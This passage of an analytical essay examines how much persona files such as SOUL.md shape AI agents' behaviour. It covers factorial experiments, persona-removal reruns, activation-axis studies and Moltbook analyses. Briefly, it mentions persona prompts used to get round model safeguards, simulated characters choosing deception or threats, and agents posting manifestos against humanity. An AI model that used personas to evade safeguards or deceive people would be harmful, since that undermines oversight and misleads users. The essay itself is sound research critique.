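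More than half of the variance remained unexplained even in the fullest analysis, which also included differences between simulation runs. Some of that is noise, and some may be interaction between persona and model, since Roytburg and Ippolito had no term for particular pairings of the two. Such an interaction would have counted as persona in EigenBench but as unexplained variance in their analysis.

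They attribute the model's growing share to adding models to the network, but part of the growth probably comes from which models they added. All 24 four-model runs in the table included both gpt-oss, which attracted the most comments, and Magistral, which attracted the fewest. Only one of the ten possible pairs of models contains both. However, the advantage of gpt-oss also grew in other four-model combinations, so the number of models may matter too.

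The shares changed a great deal when the researchers left out one model. In the two-model networks, the model explained 25.2 per cent of the variance without the runs that included Magistral, but only 2.3 per cent without those that included GLM-4, where the persona explained 13.3 per cent. Roytburg and Ippolito say that the choice of models explained more than the persona whichever model they left out, but their comparison also counts the models that the other agents in the network ran on. That is a fair way to measure what determines engagement in a network, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of an agent's own model.

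The rules of the simulation also affected the results. Normally, the software stopped agents on one model from posting once they had written more than their share of the posts. When the researchers removed this limit, without changing the personas or the models, agents on GLM-4 wrote between 74 and 83 per cent of all posts. In one three-model test, gpt-oss went from attracting more comments than expected to attracting fewer.

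### Why the two experiments disagree

The studies measured different outcomes. Wilson and colleagues measured how much an agent wrote, which a file can specify directly. Roytburg and Ippolito measured comments per post, which depend on other agents in the network, and a persona can't instruct those agents to reply. When they instead counted the total comments an agent received, the persona explained more than the model in two-model networks. Some personas led agents to post more, and more posts attracted more comments.

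Their analysis of the text suggests that the personas had plenty of influence on other outcomes. A classifier could identify the persona behind a post or comment 33 per cent of the time (2.3 per cent by chance) and the model 92 per cent of the time (20 per cent by chance). A method that captured only writing style could still recognise the models but was much worse at recognising the personas. Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the model shows mainly in an agent's style and the persona mainly in its topics. An experiment that measured topics might therefore have found that the persona mattered more than the model.

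The kind of persona is another likely reason. Oracle's file contains rules about length, questions and frequency of posting, whereas a biography such as "Agent economy analyst" supplies a subject but few instructions about how to write. The old posts provide examples of style, but other language models presumably wrote many of them, so the "persona" may include some of another model's habits. Roytburg and Ippolito suggest using real SOUL.md files in future simulations. If those files contained rules like Oracle's, the persona's share would probably rise.

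The range of models differed too. The Columbia experiment used commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, while the simulations used smaller open-weight ones. Leaving out a single small model could move the share explained by the choice of model from 10 per cent to 2 or 25 per cent, so neither experiment is a good guide to what that share would be for another set of models.

Results from other experiments widen the range. *Stable Personas* (2026) measured how strongly a model expressed its assigned persona. The persona explained about 90 per cent of the variance, which is unsurprising because it described the outcome being measured. *Measure what Matters* (2025) examined how models with personas responded to various scenarios, and the persona explained only 3.7 per cent of the variance.

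| Source | Outcome | Persona's share | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stable Personas* | Expression of the persona, as rated by observers | 89.5% | 2.6% |
| Chang and colleagues | Kindness, as judged by other models | 79%, including interaction | 21% |
| Roytburg and Ippolito, two models | Comments received per post | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| Roytburg and Ippolito, four models | Comments received per post | 5.6% | 31.7% |
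| *Measure what Matters* | Responses to scenarios | 3.7% | Not separated |

The persona's share in the last row, 3.7 per cent, is low partly because the scenario explained about 39 per cent of the variance. When scenarios call for very different responses, they add to the total variance, so the persona explains a smaller share of it even if its effect is steady across scenarios. The analysis also had no term for the interaction between persona and scenario, so the researchers treat the figure as a lower bound.

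That interaction can be very large. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) varied both the persona and the story around a task. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in how often agents read, talked or ran tests as the persona did. But within a single story, changing the persona could move the success rate from 0 to 100 per cent, a difference that the overall shares of variance could hide.

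A broad measure can also miss an effect. *Is this machine playing?* removed SOUL.md from five Claude Code agents, shortened the system prompt, and found no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up. The file may still have affected how long the agents spent on each activity or what they wrote about it.

The owner of the translation bureau should therefore choose an outcome she cares about, such as reminders sent to clients who have promised to pay, and include the kinds of inbox her agent handles. She should also report the rates for each kind of inbox separately, because a file that doubles the number of reminders to bereaved clients could account for a tiny share of the total variance if most of her inboxes contain ordinary late invoices.

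## Remove the persona at a single decision to see what it changed

An agent can obey its file perfectly without the file having any effect, for example if SOUL.md contains "Be polite to clients" and the model would be polite anyway. A factorial swap measures a file's average effect over many runs. To find out whether the persona changed one decision, an experimenter has to rerun the agent from that point without the persona.

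### Adherence and efficacy

Adherence is the share of decisions in which the agent acted as its persona calls for. Efficacy is the share in which it did so and would have acted differently without the persona. *ANIMASK*, which compares story characters with and without their personas, sorts decisions into four cells. The counts below are invented, for 200 decisions by a bureau agent whose persona is a patient liaison for clients.

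| | The agent acted as the persona calls for | The agent did something else |
|---|---|---|
| Same action without the persona | 130 (obeyed but not needed) | 18 (overridden by the default) |
| Different action without the persona | 34 (effective) | 18 (neither) |

Adherence is (130 + 34)/200 = 82 per cent, and efficacy is 34/200 = 17 per cent. An owner who counted only the decisions that followed the persona would credit it with all 164, though the agent would have made 130 of them anyway. The last cell covers cases where the persona seems to have changed the action, but not to the one it calls for. For example, the persona might call for waiting, but the agent offers the client a discount with the persona and sends a reminder without it.

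### How ANIMASK reruns a decision

The researchers used fiction because its characters have explicit values and conflicting goals. They took 20 English short stories and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, and checked that none of the models they tested could recall them. The procedure has six steps.

1. A model builds a simulated world from the first 50 to 70 per cent of a story. Each main character gets a persona with traits, a manner of speaking, relationships, private knowledge and goals.
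2. One model, the actor, plays all the main characters from that point on. Other models decide who acts next and what follows from each action, but nothing directs the plot.
3. At five points, each character answers interview questions outside the story. A judge model grades the answers to check that the persona is still present.
4. The judge lists the decisions that had consequences.
5. For each decision, the judge reads the persona and the situation, but not the action. It names the action strength that the persona calls for, and may add one neighbouring strength if the persona clearly supports it.
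6. The actor makes the same decision again with "You are a character in this story" in place of the persona. It keeps the character's name, location, factual memories and the history so far. The judge then labels both actions without knowing which is which.

The labels form a five-step scale. The examples from the bureau are invented.

| Label | Meaning | Example with an unpaid invoice |
|---|---|---|
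| Yield | Gives way or accepts the other side's terms | Writes off the debt |
| Hold | Waits or avoids acting | Leaves the matter until next week |
| Press | Pursues the goal by ordinary means | Sends a reminder |
| Oppose | Openly refuses, accuses or demands | Refuses new work until the client pays |
| Cross | Uses force, threats, theft or deception, or breaks a rule | Claims falsely that a court case has begun |

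In one story, Lady Isolde Varne orders two restorers, Caspar and Nell, to wait in separate rooms. Caspar's persona puts solidarity above comfort, so the judge expected him to oppose her. He refused to leave Nell when he had the persona, but without it he headed for the room as directed while looking for exits. The judge labelled that second action as pressing, which is debatable because this scale counts complying under pressure as yielding. Both pressing and yielding differ from opposing her, so the decision counts as effective under either label.

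Isolde shows the opposite result. Her persona places her supremacy above any moral restraint, and she scored 100 for traits at every interview. Yet at one decision that called for force, she chose a more cautious option, and the model made the same choice without her persona. Across characters, the correlation between interview scores for traits and efficacy ranged from −0.22 to +0.09, depending on the model. Asking an agent about its values is therefore a poor way to predict whether those values will change what it does.

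### The persona's call and the model's willingness

*ANIMASK* uses a working formula for how the two combine:

π_M(a | c, h) ∝ q_c(a | h) × w_M(a | h)

The left side is still the action's probability, but c now stands for the persona alone. The factor q_c is how strongly the persona calls for the action, and w_M is the model's tendency to produce it regardless of persona. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each product by the total of all the products gives the probabilities. Here is an invented case with three possible actions.

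| Action | Persona's call | Model's willingness | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 23% |
| Press | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | 63% |
| Cross | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 14% |

The persona gives the most weight to crossing a line, but the agent usually presses. Without the persona, every action gets equal weight, so the probabilities return to the model's own willingness of 50, 45 and 5 per cent. If the model has zero willingness to take an action, no persona can produce it.

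The researchers use the formula to organise their measurements and don't test it directly. For any one model, a suitable choice of q_c can make the formula fit almost any behaviour. It becomes testable only if q_c is the same for every model, because the persona should then multiply the odds of an action by the same factor in each. The invented models A and B from the first section would not fit this prediction. The persona raised A's probability of objecting from 0.75 to 0.80, which takes the odds from 3 to 4, a factor of about 1.3. It raised B's from 0.10 to 0.80, which takes the odds from 1/9 to 4, a factor of 36. Two such models would interpret the same persona differently, so a single q_c couldn't describe both.

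### What the reruns found

The six actor models each played all 40 stories, which gave 240 replays and 3,846 decisions. The main results use only the 2,824 decisions made by characters who passed the interviews. Characters who failed had slightly higher efficacy under every model, so excluding them didn't inflate efficacy. The difference column is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Actor | Default within what the persona accepts | Adherence with the persona | Difference, in points | Efficacy |
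|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 86% | 12 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% | 83% | 10 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81% | 83% | 2 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74% | 86% | 12 | 18% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72% | 80% | 8 | 16% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 74% | 84% | 10 | 16% |

The default behaviour was already acceptable under the persona in about three in four decisions. The persona changed the outcome in fewer than one in five decisions, according to the efficacy measure.

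Even that may be too high, because the actor made each decision only once with the persona and once without it, at a setting that allows random variation. Suppose a persona has no effect, and the model takes the called-for action 80 per cent of the time either way. If the two runs are independent, the model will take the action with the persona but not without it in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent of cases, which is the efficacy reported for three of the six models.

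Chance can't fully explain this, though, because it would produce just as many cases in which only the run without the persona complied. The published figures imply that such cases made up roughly 5 to 7 per cent of decisions. The difference column accounts for chance, since random changes in opposite directions cancel out. By that measure, the personas raised compliance by 8 to 12 points in five models and by only 2 in Gemini.

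*ANIMASK* concludes that where the model diverges from the persona, the model is more cautious. Actions taken without the persona support this as a claim about the model's default behavior, since they were weaker than the persona called for at about one decision in six and stronger at about one in ten. But the breakdown by type of call shows that actions taken with the persona in place were stronger than it called for more often than they were weaker.

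| | Weaker than the call | Matches the call | Stronger than the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the persona | about 17% | about 74% | about 10% |
| With the persona (calculated) | about 7% | about 83% | about 10% |

The persona removed more than half of the cases where the model did too little, but almost none of those where it did too much. The researchers' stronger claim is that the model sets a ceiling on how far a character will go. This rests mainly on cases that called for crossing a line, where characters did something milder 20 per cent of the time. No action can be stronger than the top label, so every miss there has to look like caution. At the other end of the scale, characters missed 33 per cent of the cases that called for yielding, always by being too forceful. Random variation and labelling errors would push results at both ends towards the middle.

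The model wasn't especially cautious without the persona, either. At decisions where the persona called for crossing a line, the model still crossed one 66 per cent of the time when the persona was removed. Crossing a line includes concealing key facts, so these choices weren't necessarily violent.

### Removing the persona from the whole run

All these reruns kept a history that the persona had already influenced. Suppose the bureau's patient persona led the agent to agree on a payment plan with a client in May. In July, the owner reruns one decision without the persona, and the agent still doesn't send a reminder because the plan is in its inbox. These probabilities of sending a reminder are invented.

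| Persona in July | History | Probability of a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Produced with the persona | 0.05 |
| Removed | Produced with the persona | 0.10 |
| Removed | Produced without the persona | 0.70 |

Local removal gives an effect of 5 points, the difference between the first two rows. The total effect is 65 points, the difference between the first and third rows. The other 60 points came through the history.

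*ANIMASK* deals with this by treating efficacy as a lower bound on how often the persona changed the action, and adherence as an upper bound. For GPT-5.5, the true figure would then be between 17 and 86 per cent. The upper bound assumes that whenever a persona changes an action, the new action is one the persona calls for. The lower bound assumes that the rerun will produce the same label if the persona made no difference, but random variation can change the label too. The researchers argue that broad labels absorb this variation, but they report no reruns with the persona left in, which would have shown how much remains.

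They did remove the personas from whole runs for one model, GPT-5.5. Its replays tended to stall even with personas. Across all six actors, only seven of 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. Without personas, GPT-5.5's stories moved further from the originals, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale of plot intensity and 0.57 on progress towards resolving the conflict. The personas had therefore closed about a quarter of the gap on each measure. They made no measurable difference to mood or to the warmth of relationships.

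A whole-run comparison includes effects that build up over time, but it can't show which decision the persona changed, because the two runs soon diverge and no longer contain the same decisions. It would also make extra work for the bureau. Once the agent without a persona sends a different email, the saved client replies no longer fit, and somebody has to write or simulate new ones.

### An agent that lost its persona

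A fault in a working agent provides evidence about how much the conversation history matters. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated Paul, an agent running on a customised version of OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.5. After several scheduled checks, the agent answered a greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else and denying that it could message its user on Discord. The software had included the persona in the prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one, though the conversation history remained.

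Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault. When the persona was missing and the previous exchanges were scheduled checks, the agent made at least one of three errors in 37 of 40 sessions: it confused its identity, failed to recognise the channel or included a code meant for the software. With the persona in every prompt, none of 20 sessions had any of these errors. The failure rate was the same after one check as after fifteen. But when the persona was missing after a conversation with a person that was full of references to the persona, none of 20 sessions showed confusion about identity.

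In that last condition, deleting the persona in a local removal test would have no effect, even though the persona had shaped the conversation that was now keeping it going. Anyone who reruns a single decision should therefore look at what immediately preceded it.

Removing the persona can also produce behaviour that might not appear in either version of the agent. Paul's strange reply depended on a user greeting Paul by name while the prompt described a different assistant. When the greeting left out the name, the visible confusion disappeared in all ten sessions, but all ten agents identified themselves as Claude when asked. In such cases, removing the persona at a single decision can overstate its effect. *ANIMASK* keeps the character's name, which probably reduces this problem.

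The experiment covered one agent on one model, and it measured identity rather than consequential choices. The missing text also included the instructions for scheduled checks and information about the channel, so the persona wasn't the only thing removed. Still, restoring the text corrected the behaviour in 10 of 10 sessions, and Fraile Navarro got the same result after restoring it without an explicit reference to Discord.

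### The default and the judge

The agents that called themselves Claude had returned to an identity that Anthropic trained. *ANIMASK*'s default is also a trained assistant, given a character's facts, so its caution may reflect how developers currently train models.

The boundary between facts and persona is also uncertain. One character's list of memories includes her wish to understand a woman with magical powers "more than anything", which is more a motive than an event. If such lines stay in the context, the default contains some of the persona and efficacy will be too low. The researchers tried only one boundary. The bureau's owner would face the same choice over "Owner wants me to chase late payers" in MEMORY.md, and could run the test with and without that line.

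The judge model's labels are another source of error. Three researchers independently labelled a sample of actions, and the judge's labels matched their majority view more closely than the researchers' labels matched one another. The judge's Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.71 for actions taken with the persona and 0.66 for those without. These scores are respectable, but efficacy depends on both labels being right. On the 150 decisions with human labels for both actions, efficacy was 18 per cent by the human labels and 25 per cent by the judge's. The sample deliberately contained many disagreements, so neither figure estimates the overall rate, but the gap suggests that the judge's errors make personas look more effective than they are.

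For her own agent, the owner can reduce the random variation by running each saved decision ten times with the persona and ten times without it. If the agent sends a reminder in nine of ten runs either way, the persona probably has little direct effect on that decision. She can also choose an outcome she can check without a judge, such as whether an email went out.

### Characters that share one build

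*ANIMASK*'s researchers acknowledge that they haven't measured whether their results carry over from stories to working agents. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) includes a case study closer to everyday use, in which Brennan and Cheong built seventeen characters for a workplace messaging system. All seventeen had the same model, tools and memory setup, so only the persona differed.

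All seventeen answered factual questions correctly, but in very different styles. Brennan and Cheong compared the open-ended advice of a sceptical character with that of a warm, earnest one. The table shows how many pieces of advice each character gave.

| Request | Both characters | Sceptical only | Earnest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest feedback on a friend's weak novel | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| A coworker who takes credit for the user's work | 3 | 3 | 0 |

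Both recommended a calm, direct conversation with the coworker and suggested almost the same words for it. Only the sceptical character advised gathering evidence and taking it to a manager. Brennan and Cheong infer that the main advice comes from the model and that the persona changes the details.

That fits *ANIMASK*'s finding that personas often specify what the model would do anyway, but the comparison had no version without a persona, so it can't show whether the shared advice was the model's default. Both personas may have called for it, or it may be good advice that most models would give. Small differences in the advice can also matter a great deal, since a user who documents the coworker's behaviour may end up in a very different position from one who doesn't.

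Each character also answered each question only once, in one continuous conversation, so some of the differences may be due to chance or to earlier questions. Some characters remarked that they were being tested, which could have affected their answers. Brennan and Cheong now repeat each question in fresh sessions.

In their second system, the documents a persona retrieves may be a better outcome to measure than the advice it gives. Six personas search the same archive of about 6,900 documents, each with its own rules about what to look for and what to ignore. Comparing the documents that two personas return for the same query shows whether the persona changes what the user sees or only how the results are described. Brennan and Cheong propose this comparison but don't report figures for it.

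### What internal activations add

The tests so far compare what agents do. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a model's usual assistant persona.

Researchers had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 240 questions both as the ordinary assistant and in 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average across roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. The difference is a direction in activation space, which they call the Assistant Axis. A response's position along it indicates how closely the model's internal state resembles that of the ordinary assistant.

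The direction also affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues shifted the activations away from the assistant end, the models more often adopted a role completely. For example, a Qwen model playing an economist claimed to have been born in São Paulo instead of mentioning its developer. In another experiment, they set a minimum position along the axis, a technique called activation capping. If the minimum is 5, the software moves a response at 3 towards the assistant end until it reaches 5, and leaves a response at 6 unchanged. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that used a persona to get round the model's safeguards, without reducing the model's scores on tests of ability.

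Lu and colleagues also followed the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The activations stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. Brennan and Cheong cite this work as evidence of the opposite, that models drift back towards the default assistant. The conversations had no system prompt, so they don't show what happens to a persona from a configuration file.

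The evidence for drift towards the default is behavioural. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the personas of fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, and continued each dialogue for more than 100 rounds. Although the persona stayed in the system message, the models' answers gradually became more like those they gave without it. The change was larger when users brought practical tasks than when they asked the characters about themselves. *ANIMASK* found no such fading, perhaps because its replays were much shorter (a median of 18 rounds) and its software supplied the persona again for each action.

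Both kinds of drift might occur because recent messages outweigh the starting point. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, the content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the next response's position on the axis. Coding agents may also drift in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that some models drifted from their intended assistant manner over long coding tasks, and that a single reminder largely restored it.

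An agent's activations can reveal a change that doesn't show in its transcript. Two agents may both politely decline to send a reminder while one is much further from its usual assistant state. But an agent's position on the axis doesn't identify the persona or show that it caused the decision. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, as Lu and colleagues point out, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers. Across all roles, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harm (0.39 to 0.52).

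A shift along the axis may even be unrelated to the behaviour in question. In *Social Priors* (2026), training had moved models along the axis and changed which claims they endorsed. Capping the shift didn't affect the endorsements, so the shift probably didn't cause that change. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and doesn't treat it as the only true location of the assistant persona.

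An owner could combine the two methods by recording activations while rerunning a decision with and without SOUL.md. If both the action and the activations changed, the owner could repeat the run with the persona while capping the activations, to test whether the internal shift contributed to the action. This requires a model with public weights, such as Ash's Kimi K2.5, and somebody would first have to find the axis for that model. An owner whose agent runs on Claude or GPT through a provider can only compare the agent's actions with and without the file.

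## Check claims that behaviour arose without human direction

People who see someone else's agent do something surprising usually can't rerun it, and the owner may never have published its configuration files. Nearly everyone who followed Moltbook in early 2026 was in this position. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how agents on the site claimed to be conscious, announced a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. Many people took this behaviour as a sign of emerging machine intelligence.

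An apparently spontaneous post can come from at least four sources. In this table, the post is about the agent's own consciousness.

| Source | How it could lead to the post | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A person acting at the time | The owner types the post, or tells the agent to write one | The trigger message and the log of tool calls |
| A person's standing instructions | Months earlier, the owner wrote "You believe that you are conscious" in SOUL.md | The captured prompt and the file's version history |
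| A template | The default SOUL.md contains "You're becoming someone", and the owner never changed it | A comparison with the framework's templates |
| The model's disposition | The model writes about consciousness under many different files | Runs with other files, and without the relevant lines |

Evidence that nobody prompted an agent on the day it wrote a post rules out only human direction at that time. The agent may still have been following its owner's old instructions or a template the owner never read, or the model may tend to write such posts. People tend to call the agent autonomous in all three cases, but only the model's own tendency is close to what they usually mean by emergence. These causes can also combine. Other agents' posts may influence the agent too, but that raises the same question about what produced those posts.

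### Inferring human involvement from posting times

Li tried to detect people acting at the time by looking at when agents posted. OpenClaw agents checked Moltbook on a schedule, initially every four hours or more. Li therefore expected agents left alone to post at fairly regular intervals, and agents whose owners prompted them at odd moments to post irregularly. The measure was the coefficient of variation:

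CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

An agent that posts at intervals of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours has a CoV of 0.18. With intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still 4 hours but the CoV is 1.30.

Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days, and classified the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of classified agents |
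|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The other 82 per cent of agents had posted too rarely to classify, so Li identified human influence in about one in ten of all agents.

For each of six viral themes, Li then found the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords and looked up its author's posting timing. Li also compared how common each theme was before and after a security breach took the site offline. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand after the breach, so Li expected themes that depended on human effort to fade. A theme counted as "likely human-seeded" if its earliest author had a CoV above 1.0 or if its share of content fell by more than half after the breach.

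| Theme | Timing of the earliest author | Fall after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
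| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li concludes that the viral narratives were "overwhelmingly human-driven" and stresses that none of them began with a clearly autonomous agent. But Li could classify only four of the six authors, and only 15.3 per cent of all classified agents counted as autonomous, so four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

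The declines after the restart are also hard to interpret. Talk of "my human" fell more than talk of consciousness, yet Li attributes the talk of "my human" to Moltbook's skill file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. If a theme that came from a template can fade this much, fading isn't good evidence that people were prompting it. The same file suggested discussing "AI/agent life", so talk of consciousness may have come partly from a template as well.

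The earliest match for the consciousness keywords was a post that compared error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. It may have had little to do with the posts that later went viral, because the keywords included "awareness" and "existence". Language models write such comparisons easily, though Li takes the post's sophistication as a sign of careful human composition.

### What irregular timing can mean

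The shutdown could make a perfectly regular agent look human-influenced. Li puts its length at 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. Suppose an agent posts exactly every 4 hours, except during a 44-hour shutdown. Nine intervals of 4 hours and one of 44 have a mean of 8 hours, a standard deviation of 12 hours and a CoV of 1.5. Even if the agent kept to its schedule for the rest of the 14 days, its CoV would still be just over 1.0. Li describes excluding intervals under a second but does not mention excluding the shutdown.

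Between 7 and 10 February, well after the restart, 39.3 per cent of agents had regular timing, compared with 15.3 per cent over the whole period. Li attributes the difference to the length of the period measured, since agents can look regular over a few days and irregular over two weeks. That may explain part of the difference, but the shutdown could have contributed too.

An agent that posts selectively can also fail the test. If it checks the site on a fixed schedule and posts with probability p at each check, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its checks has a CoV of 0.71, which Li would class as unclear. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to be classed as autonomous.

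Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing in nearly the opposite way. Of the 100 most active agents still running in March, 99 had irregular timing, and the researchers take their rapid bursts as a sign of automation. One agent produced 58,995 posts and comments, with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. This analysis included comments and covered only the busiest accounts, so it doesn't directly contradict Li's. But it shows that a high CoV is compatible with an agent running without a person operating it.

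Li's main validation is that 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing. But every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so an early return may only show that the owner was attentive. Elsewhere, Li reports that agents on a schedule resumed before human operators re-engaged, which conflicts with this account. Li also acknowledges having no posts of known origin to test the method on.

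There is better evidence than the timing that people were involved in Moltbook's viral posts. Li cites the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media, which found that an exposed database let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. Li may therefore be right about many of the viral posts.

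Even a perfect timing method couldn't identify who wrote an agent's values. Suppose two agents post exactly every four hours, so both have a CoV of zero. One has a SOUL.md in which its owner wrote "You are the prophet of a new machine religion", and the other has the default file. The schedule determines when each agent runs and the file influences what it writes, so the timing would be the same whoever wrote the file. At most, regular timing suggests that nobody prompted a particular post, and even that isn't certain because, as Li points out, an owner can schedule prompts.

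### Biographies in place of hidden files

Researchers who can't see an agent's SOUL.md can still read its public biography. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used biographies to study 148,335 Moltbook agents over about a month, though only 22.2 per cent had one of at least 50 characters. They used a language model to represent the meaning of each biography, post and comment as a list of numbers, then calculated how similar each agent's writing was to its biography.

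To find out how much similarity to expect by chance, they also paired posts and comments with the biographies of random agents. Five per cent of these random pairs scored above 0.698. When paired with the biography of the agent that wrote them, 5.8 per cent of posts and 11.0 per cent of comments scored above that threshold. Posts therefore exceeded it only slightly more often than the random pairs did, and comments about twice as often.

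Feng and colleagues conclude that agents' declared interests don't drive the vast majority of their activity. But the threshold is strict, and a post can be relevant to a biography without reaching it. Their data also include machine-readable commands for trading a token, which made up 57.2 per cent of all posts on the site. If agents with biographies posted some of these commands, they would lower the measured agreement between posts and biographies without revealing much about how the agents write in ordinary conversation.

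The agreement also weakened over time. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 after the first day to 0.476 after the seventh. The median for random pairs was 0.491, so the agents' writing ended up about as close to a stranger's biography as to their own. Feng and colleagues suspect outside influences, including social rewards, because an agent's posts were less similar to its biography after its most upvoted one. But if similarity falls with time anyway, posts after almost any date will tend to be less similar than those before it. New agents may also begin by introducing themselves, which would make their earliest posts unusually close to their biographies.

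Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9 per cent of agents never posted in a community that matched their biography. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that agents ignored their biographies. An agent whose biography mentions chess could write about chess every day in Moltbook's main community and still be counted in that figure, and 85.6 per cent of the agents in *MoltNet* took part in only one community. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 92.5 per cent of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions, so an agent had little reason to look for chess in a chess community.

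An agent's website biography is a poor substitute for its SOUL.md because the model may not receive the biography when the agent posts. The biographies in the Carnegie Mellon simulations affected agents' topics, but those were in the system prompt.

The biography and SOUL.md can also differ in content. A biography such as "I help my human with chess" gives a subject, whereas a SOUL.md may describe the agent's manner at length without mentioning any subject. A comparison of topics could easily miss the effect of a persona like the terse Oracle in the Columbia experiment. An owner can also rewrite SOUL.md and leave the biography unchanged. Weak agreement with a biography therefore doesn't show that the agent ignored its configuration files, much less that its behaviour arose without them.

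Researchers without access to the configuration files can still rule out some explanations. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for signs that Moltbook agents adapted to one another. They found that agents hardly responded to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and that no lasting leaders or shared points of reference emerged. If they are right, social influence among agents explains little of what individual agents wrote. They attribute how the agents developed to the "underlying model or initial prompt", but could not determine which.

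### The claim that operators' files determine everything

Unlike *MoltNet*, *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes agents on Moltbook as closer to "directed personas" than independent actors. According to the company, human-written configuration files determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it engages with.

10a Labs presents this as background and doesn't test it. It grouped 4,943 widely discussed posts by topic and had a language model classify 228,684 posts by how harmful they were. Neither analysis included any agent's configuration files, so neither could connect a belief or topic to a line in those files.

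The claim also overstates the operators' role. 10a Labs counts MEMORY.md as a human-written file, although agents write most of it. An operator's SOUL.md may also be template text. The most common topic among the widely discussed posts was how agents keep memories between sessions. Some operators may have asked for posts about this, but a template could also have prompted them. For example, *Is this machine playing?* includes a SOUL.md that imitates OpenClaw's format and style and contains the line "Each session, you wake up fresh."

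The company acknowledges that the model and the platform may also shape behaviour. Its evidence of people acting at the time is more concrete. It identified two spam campaigns that posted in bursts, peaking at about 5,000 posts in one minute. It also notes that people can get past the site's entry test and post through agents' accounts with a script.

*MoltNet* and *When Agents Talk* don't necessarily contradict each other, because an agent could follow its SOUL.md closely while ignoring its biography. Neither study examined the behaviour of agents whose SOUL.md files were known, so neither can show how much those files affected it.

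### An agent told to be curious

*Is this machine playing?* provides much better evidence, because its researchers published the agent's files and ran some agents without the persona. They put an agent called Eko on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left it there for 30 hours. In the main experiment, thirteen separate Eko agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The agents climbed hills, stacked cubes into towers, laid out constellations and used the rock as a bowling ball. The paper presents this as what an agent does "when nobody tells it what to do".

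Nobody gave Eko a task, but along with the lines about curiosity and boredom, its SOUL.md contained "You love exploring and learning new things." Whenever Eko ended its turn, the software sent it a message asking it not to stop and to continue doing whatever it wanted. Sitting still for 30 hours would have gone against both the file and the messages, so Eko was partly following instructions when it explored. The persona may also have affected how Eko described its life there. One agent's SOUL.md contained "You live in your world. You were born there," so its goodbye to "Mesa World" before a reset may reflect the file rather than attachment to the place.

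The researchers' removal test, described earlier, covered only Claude:

| Model and coding tool | With SOUL.md | Without SOUL.md and with a shorter system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | Wide range of activities (13 agents) | No clear difference in range (5 agents) |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Much narrower range (5 agents) | Not run |
| Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code | Much narrower range (5 agents) | Not run |

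These results are good evidence that the variety didn't depend mainly on the line about curiosity. Claude explored widely without that line, and GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 explored much less even with it. The coding tools also differed, and each had its own built-in prompt, so the variety may come from the combination of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Code rather than from the model alone.

Five agents are also too few to detect moderate differences. For instance, four of the original thirteen agents built a tower at least ten blocks high. Even if the persona had no effect on tower building, a group of five would contain no such builder about 16 per cent of the time.

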